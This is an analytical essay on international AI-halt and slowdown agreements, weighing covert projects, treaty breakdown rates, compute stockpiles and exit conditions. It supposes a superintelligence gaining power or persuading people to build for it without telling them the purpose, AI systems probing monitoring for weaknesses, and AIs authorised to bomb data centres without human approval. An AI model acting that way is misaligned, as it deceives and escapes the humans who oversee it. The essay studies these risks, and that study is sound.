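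During a long halt, nobody outside a secret project would know how much it could have achieved. A MIRI researcher discusses letting international authorities run their own closely supervised version of such a project, using only as many chips as they think a cheat might have. This could work like a security test, but the researcher also worries that the authorities might build something dangerous while trying to match a secret project that doesn't exist.

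### What open research would give away

A covert project doesn't have to discover everything for itself. Plan A's open research would help it, and one of the plan's co-authors has estimated how much of the progress made under the plan it could use. The estimates assume that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data, and half from larger training runs. A hidden project can copy a published algorithm, but it can benefit from someone else's training run only if it steals the model's weights. So the share it can use is

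½ × (share of algorithms and data that leaks) + ½ × (share of weights that leaks)

| Rule for research | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Progress a covert project could use | Safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all methods | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated auditors release agreed findings | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Keep methods secret, with almost no communication from auditors | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

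The co-author labels the 67%, 47% and 14% as the shares that developers successfully defend, but the totals add up only if these percentages are the shares that leak.

Suppose a secret project would need 20 years on its own, and leaked progress reduces its work in proportion. It would need about 12 years under the most open rule, 15 with isolated auditors and 19 under the most secretive rule. The co-author still prefers openness because it allows outside scrutiny and spreads power more widely. Plan A is meant to limit the leaks by getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy.

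That is a reasonable trade for a slowdown. But if a halt includes a research ban that works, there is little new progress to leak, so the parties don't have to choose between informing the public and helping cheats. A covert project could still use everything researchers published before the halt.

### Why the estimates of success differ

The scenario's figure of less than 10% is the chance that a covert project both stays undetected and makes fast enough progress, or h × s in the formula. A comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), apparently from a member of the team, gives a chance of around 10% that such a project reaches AI better than top human experts before 2040, undetected and with about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. But the co-author who made the leakage estimates puts the risk from covert projects under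 Plan A at about 20%.

The 20% also covers a project that is merely on track to overtake the deal, which could force the other countries to abandon their slow pace. They would presumably react only if they knew of or suspected the project, so the 20% must include some projects that don't stay hidden. It is also an all-things-considered judgement, so it should allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

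A second possible cheater would account for some of the difference. If the United States and China were both certain to try, and each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19%. But the co-author thinks the chance that either would attempt a significant project may be low, so most of the gap probably comes from near misses and doubts about the model. The team members also had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan.

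The final risk depends heavily on which figure is used. If a government has a 30% chance of trying and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries, the chance of a successful project is 3%. With d at 50%, that adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the whole 20% counted as success, covert projects would add 10 percentage points. Even then, the same co-author considers them a smaller danger than an open breakdown of the deal, which the team thinks has about a 50% chance of happening within ten years.

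### If dangerous AI needed only a few chips

All these estimates assume that dangerous AI takes a very large number of chips. One commenter on *AI 2040* says the plan depends on this, and wants governments to treat improvements in algorithmic efficiency as the plan's main warning sign. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks researchers would get to human-level AI by experimenting with small models. He expects that once they have found and developed the right approach, tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence from scratch.

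The human brain is evidence that much more efficient methods are possible. Another commenter assumes that running a brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what one H100 can do. At that speed, a brain performs about 8 × 10²³ operations in its first 25 years. That is less than the 10²⁴ at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, and sixteen H100s could perform that many in about a year and a half. With a method as efficient as the brain's, a covert project with 500,000 H100e could run half a million human-level minds at once. But nobody knows such a method, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. The calculation also leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth.

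A commenter on Mowshowitz's post says that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than frontier systems have been rare. People have long tried to come up with brainlike designs without success, which suggests that finding one is hard, although advances in neuroscience might help. This is a fair answer for a ten-year deal, but the risk adds up over a longer one. If the chance of such a discovery were 0.5% a year, it would be about 5% over ten years and 33% over eighty.

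MIRI's researchers cite an early study which found that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than sixteen H100s provide. If that is typical, chip controls alone would prevent only about a third of new ideas. The commenter's estimate that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute could still be right, because that third could account for most of the progress. Researchers also often need a large training run to find out whether an idea that worked in a small experiment still works at scale.

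Besides their research ban, Scher and colleagues would therefore have inspectors compare the code for each monitored training run with a list of approved methods. This would stop cheats from testing new methods at scale on monitored chips, but not on hidden chips.

A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms might improve at about a third of the present rate. The compute needed for a given capability would then take 7.7 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of the 2.6 calculated earlier. That delay would be valuable but far too short for a halt meant to last generations.

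A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog makes a similar argument about hardware. The reader expects unconventional analogue computers to gain ground between 2030 and 2035, and thinks that one using about 20 watts might then run a model as large as today's best. This argument is much more speculative because it depends on scaling up laboratory demonstrations. If it happened, a register of conventional AI chips would miss these computers.

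A method for building dangerous AI with fewer chips would make nearly every part of the risk worse, because a small project is easier to hide, can finish sooner, and is within reach of many more people. Reducing the number of hidden chips from 500,000 to 50,000 would help a great deal if dangerous AI needs a million chips, but hardly at all if it needs a hundred.

### What a successful project could do

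A secret project could build the most capable AI in the world without causing a catastrophe. The commenter who doubts governments would try to cheat points out that a somewhat smarter AI might still need robots, factories and many more chips before it could overpower anyone. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, others would probably notice the construction and bomb it. The commenter thinks Plan A is more vulnerable, because a hidden AI could help its owners seize some of the huge data centres and robots the plan allows.

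This argument works well for AI slightly better than today's, but less well for superintelligence. A system far more capable than people might find a way to gain power without building much, or might persuade people to build what it needs without telling them the purpose. Someone who thinks superintelligence could do either should put d close to the chance that the system is misaligned.

Secrecy could make misalignment more likely. A hidden team couldn't ask outsiders to check its work, would have few chips to spare for safety research, and would have a reason to hurry if it feared discovery. But a project that began after decades of successful alignment research might be able to copy a safe method, in which case d would be lower than it is today.

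Even an aligned system could be catastrophic under the broader definitions of doom, because it would serve a government that had secretly broken the agreement, and that government might use it to make its rule permanent.

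## How an agreement could end, and the risk afterwards

A halt can fail without any secret project, because a government can leave openly. It lasts only as long as every government able to wreck it keeps complying, and over eighty years, people who are not yet in office will make most of those decisions. The United States will hold twenty presidential elections in that time. If each winner had a 5% chance of pulling out, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did, and China could leave too.

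One of Plan A's co-authors estimates, in a supplement about "deal decline", that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or weakening significantly in its first ten years. If the yearly chance h is constant, then (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.5 and h is about 6.7%. At that rate, the chance of either is 75% over twenty years and 99.6% over eighty. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting eighty years, h would have to be about 0.9%.

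The yearly chance of a breakdown probably isn't constant, though. Suppose half of all possible agreements are sturdy, with a 1% chance of breaking down each year, and half are fragile, with a 21% chance. Half of all agreements still fail within ten years, but nine in ten of the survivors are sturdy, so the chance of a breakdown within twenty years is 59%, and 22% of agreements last eighty years. We can therefore learn fairly little from the 50% estimate about a halt meant to last generations, except that its first decade would be dangerous.

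The 50% figure is a judgement that the team doesn't treat as settled. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for a more serious look at how often past agreements declined and at how Plan A, "a much bigger deal", differs from them. An advocate of a controlled slowdown who has helped run war games about such agreements says the agreements often broke down in the games. This is weak evidence, because a war game mostly shows what its players expect governments to do.

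### The arms control record

Past treaties are the obvious place to look for a better estimate.

| Agreement | Years it lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to the present | Only North Korea has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States left |
| START | 1994–2009 | Its term ran out, and New START replaced it |
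| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty then expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States left |

START and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. New START allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries agreed to shortly before the treaty would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging that the United States wasn't complying (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). *Introducing Plan A* attributes the suspension to tensions over Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) describes it as the last treaty limiting the two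 countries' arsenals.

Better inspections would have done little to save either the Iran deal or the ABM Treaty, since the United States left both mainly because it no longer liked the terms. The Iran deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, took the United States out of it in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President George W. Bush had earlier left the ABM Treaty because it hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

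Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, reports that the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated many arms control treaties over the past 20 years. But *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's proposed treaty, treats American and Soviet arms control as a useful precedent because it involved a series of agreements. A series can keep limits in place after one treaty ends, as happened when START's successor continued to limit the two arsenals.

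If START's replacement doesn't count as a breakdown, the six agreements in the table had four breakdowns in about 132 combined years of operation. That is a breakdown rate of 3% a year, or a 26% chance over ten years. Leaving out the Non-Proliferation Treaty raises the ten-year figure to 42%. Six famous treaties are far too few for a reliable rate. Still, they suggest that 50% is pessimistic but not absurd, especially since it includes serious weakening as well as collapse.

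An AI agreement could be more or less durable than past arms control treaties suggest. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, analysed 128 such treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. A closely monitored AI agreement might last longer than those treaties did. But governments would have to give up far more, so they would have more reason to leave.

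An AI halt that worked only as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not be enough, even though that treaty has lasted. It has 190 members, but India and Pakistan stayed out and tested nuclear weapons after it took effect, Israel is widely believed to have them, and North Korea left and built its own. People can reasonably call the treaty a success because having a few more nuclear states has not so far led to nuclear war. An AI halt with four exceptions would be a failure, though, if one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone.

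### What a breakdown would leave behind

Each side still had its nuclear deterrent when the ABM Treaty ended, but the end of an AI agreement would restart the race, possibly from a worse position. Suppose an agreement has a 50% chance of breaking down and removes practically all the risk if it survives. It raises the overall risk only if a breakdown leaves the world with more than twice the risk it would have faced with no agreement. Someone who puts the risk without an agreement at 10% should therefore worry about any deal whose breakdown would raise it above 20%. But because the risk can't exceed 100%, someone who puts it at 50% or more should want the deal however badly a breakdown might go.

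Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks Plan A could leave the world in a much worse position. The plan pauses software progress in about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. It still lets countries keep building chips, which help with safety research while the deal holds but would speed up the explosion if the deal broke down. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures to study the fire.

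The AI Futures Project expects the world's compute to grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold in total. One more year at that pace and six slower ones add another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the project's estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes the surge about five times faster. The hundredfold rise by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5²), and the ten-thousandfold rise by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster (5⁴).

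The results depend heavily on that factor of five. In its list of further work, the AI Futures Project gives a best guess of six for it, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. The table shows how long a surge would last if the same surge would have taken a year with 2030 compute.

| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 30 days | 2.4 days |
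| 5× | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6× | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8× | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to believe as forecasts. The project made its estimate to work out how much a cut in compute would slow progress, and that estimate may not hold through four tenfold increases. Some experiments also take time however many chips are available. But the 2033 column is still worrying, because even 30 days would give governments very little time to notice a problem, agree on what it was and act.

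As well as using its chips, a government that left the deal could start using, all at once, the published algorithms that the Consortium had banned as too dangerous. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for a surge would also grow through the 2030s. Each would know that a rival might reach superintelligence within a week or so, and might therefore go first. The available chips and algorithms would thus make a breakdown more likely as well as more dangerous.

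*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, replies that the danger may depend less on the surge's speed than on what people know about alignment when it begins, and they would learn a lot while the agreement lasted. The surge also needn't run at full speed, since people and AI systems would both have some influence over it.

This is a good answer if researchers have nearly solved alignment by the time the deal ends. If they have only half solved it, a two-week surge leaves them no time to finish. Davidson's argument matters less to people who think an ordinary surge is 99% likely to kill everyone, since they lose little if it goes faster. It matters more to those who expect a shortage of compute to prevent a surge and who put the risk of extinction at 10%, because Plan A could cause the surge they didn't expect.

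One of Plan A's co-authors largely accepts the problem and writes that, unless the parties prepare in advance to get rid of the extra compute, it could easily make the total risk higher than if there had been no slowdown.

### Destroying each other's data centres

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a remedy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while they kept receiving coded messages from the other country. If either country found that the other had broken the deal, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The team told 80,000 Hours that the plan uses third countries so that either side could destroy the buildings without bloodshed, and therefore without starting a world war.

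The co-author favours sites near the rival because, if the data centres were far away, the two countries might fight over them, one side might keep its own, or neither might bother to attack. A country that can't defend a site near its rival is more likely to wreck the equipment as it leaves. Each side would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportions that reflected the balance before the deal, and would draw on it afterwards.

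Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Somebody would have to notice the violation very quickly, since a delay of a few days might let the surge finish. A cheat could also copy the new model's weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing the data centres. Millions of AI systems as capable as human experts could search for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Davidson proposes that AIs everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from doing this.

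The other side would then have to destroy the computers in time. A government planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and prepare to fly in troops. Keeping its forces out of the region would help. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

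Even with the means to act, a government might not want to. The United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. China would leave American data centres alone for the same reason, since the United States would respond by destroying China's. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far more pressure against blowing up an economy.

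The reserves make this worse for China. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but the reserves would be divided according to their shares before the deal, 80% and 8%. Destroying all other compute would reduce China's from a little over half of America's to a tenth. For that to be worthwhile, China would have to fear a surge more than falling that far behind.

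The same numbers could give Washington a reason to destroy the data centres even if nobody had cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests, in a comment by its author, that China might destroy them because its economy depended less on AI chips, or that an unstable American president might do so for no good reason. Governments would consider these risks before signing.

A threat doesn't have to be certain to deter people. If the other parties had a 90% chance of detecting a breach in time, an 80% chance of being able to destroy the computers and a 50% chance of deciding to, a cheat would face a 36% chance of losing nearly everything it had built. That might be enough to stop a cautious government, though perhaps not one that expected lasting supremacy.

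Davidson suggests fixing this by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres after a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before a person had looked at the evidence. It would also require governments to trust AI with the decision while they were still holding back its development because they didn't trust it.

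If the deal ended and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a far stronger position than today, because Plan A would have helped it catch up. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory in the race would probably produce a single global dictator, which would count as doom under the broader definitions. Davidson still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of a global dictatorship, and is sympathetic to it overall.

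### Freezing chip production as well

The simplest way to avoid a stockpile of chips that could drive rapid AI progress if the agreement ended is not to make more of them. Davidson leans towards a slowdown that bans new chips and chip factories and lets capabilities rise slowly through better software. The parties could switch to building chips later if that turned out to be safer. If they built the chips first, switching to Davidson's approach would mean destroying hugely valuable data centres, which people would be very reluctant to do.

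This has drawbacks. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, while more efficient designs may reason in strings of numbers that nobody can follow. Software advances also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall. The AI Futures Project says limiting compute would be easier to enforce than the rules in its own scenario.

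A full halt could freeze both chips and software. If existing chips lasted five years on average and nobody replaced them, about 14% would still work after ten years. By Davidson's rule, a surge would then take about four times as long as it would have at the start. After ten years of Plan A, a surge could be hundreds of times faster. A government that left the halt would have to restart its factories before it could make chips again, which would give other countries time to respond. Some people would go further and dismantle the chip industry. A member of the Plan A team has said this is plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but wasn't sure.

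However, a halt may be more likely to break down. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects it to be less politically stable because the economy would grow much more slowly. Voters under a halt would see only the gains they were missing, whereas under Plan A governments could use the proceeds of AI to pay every citizen a large dividend, which would give voters a reason to keep the deal.

Whether that outweighs the dry tinder depends on the numbers. Suppose a halt had a 65% chance of breaking down within ten years and left a 40% risk of catastrophe if it did, while a slowdown had a 50% chance of breaking down and left a 60% risk. The risk of catastrophe from a breakdown in that decade would be 26% for the halt and 30% for the slowdown. But the slowdown might be finished by then, with a safe superintelligence in place, while a halt that survived could still break down in the next decade.

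### How much the quality of a slowdown matters

The co-author who accepts the danger of extra compute has also estimated the chance of a "great future" under three policies:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and goes well | 95% |
| Ten-year slowdown with harsh compute caps and no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are one person's judgements, and the remaining 5% isn't a p(doom), because a future can fall short of great without being a catastrophe. The gap between the good slowdown and the crude one is 45 points, while the gap between the crude one and no slowdown is 30. The co-author thinks the length of a slowdown matters less than what people do with it. More capable AI systems can do more of the safety research, and researchers learn more from systems similar to the ones they will eventually have to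 control. A long pause before the invention of the transformer, for example, might have produced safety work that was mostly useless afterwards. Developers who aren't racing can also choose safer methods that need more compute for the same result.

By this reasoning, a good five-year slowdown could be worth more than a crude ten-year one. The co-author also warns that a slowdown that starts too early or is badly run could do harm by using up political support and the leaders' advantage over their rivals. Still, even the crude version raises the chance of a great future from 20% to 50% in these estimates, and the co-author thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing.

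The 95% chance of a great future applies to a slowdown that follows the scenario, so it assumes the deal doesn't collapse. If half of all such deals collapsed and left the same 20% chance as no slowdown, the overall chance would be 57.5%. If dry tinder reduced the chance after a collapse from 20% to 10%, the overall chance would be 52.5%. Managing a deal well is worth much less if the deal is unlikely to last.

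### Whether a halt needs an exit plan

Supporters of Plan A often object that an indefinite halt has no plan for how it ends. If the agreement will eventually collapse, they would rather build superintelligence while it still holds. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a race will resume at some point, and that it would be "better for it to happen sooner under good conditions". In a discussion of *What’s the plan for Plan A legislation*, one commenter responds to this kind of argument by saying that Plan A is much more complicated than a halt and can fail in more ways. The commenter also finds it abhorrent to hand control to AI within little more than a decade.

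Another defender of a halt says that MIRI's draft treaty has as much of an exit plan as Plan A does. The defender argues that the treaty's Executive Council could change the rules once developers produced credible evidence of safety, and that people who know more than we do should decide what counts. A critic answers that if the council starts approving new AI systems, the halt has turned into something like Plan A. The critic's stronger complaint is that the treaty would greatly slow practical safety research in the meantime, so developers might never produce the evidence. The AI Futures Project mentions other possible conditions for resuming, including reliable lie detectors, enhanced human intelligence and digital copies of human minds.

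Finke surveyed the exit terms of major security and environmental treaties and found none that set out criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early. An AI agreement would therefore have little to copy. Finke compares several conditions for relaxing the limits:

| Condition | How well it tracks the danger | How easily parties could check it | Main problem |
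|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Easily | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Moderately | Easily | Safety under the limits may say little about safety without them |
| A joint international AI project | Moderately | Easily | Governments may never manage to create one |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | Well | Less easily | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |

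Progress in safety is the condition people actually care about, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes trials in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Treaty members who had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limits too soon.

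Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Without such an outsider, Finke wouldn't include a right to withdraw.

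A halt that expires unless its members all vote to extend it gives governments a clear way out, which might make them more willing to sign. But the halt could also end because its members disagreed. If the United States and China each had an independent 80% chance of voting for an extension, the chance that both did would be only 64%. Companies that expected the vote to fail would buy chips and prepare training runs beforehand, which would again make a rapid restart possible.

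Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay in place if governments disagree, which is safer if AI is still dangerous. But one government could then prolong the halt after the danger had passed, and another that saw no way to change the rules might leave the agreement. An exit plan needs to specify who decides when to lift the limits and what happens if they can't agree. It doesn't need to specify exactly what would make superintelligence safe, which nobody knows.
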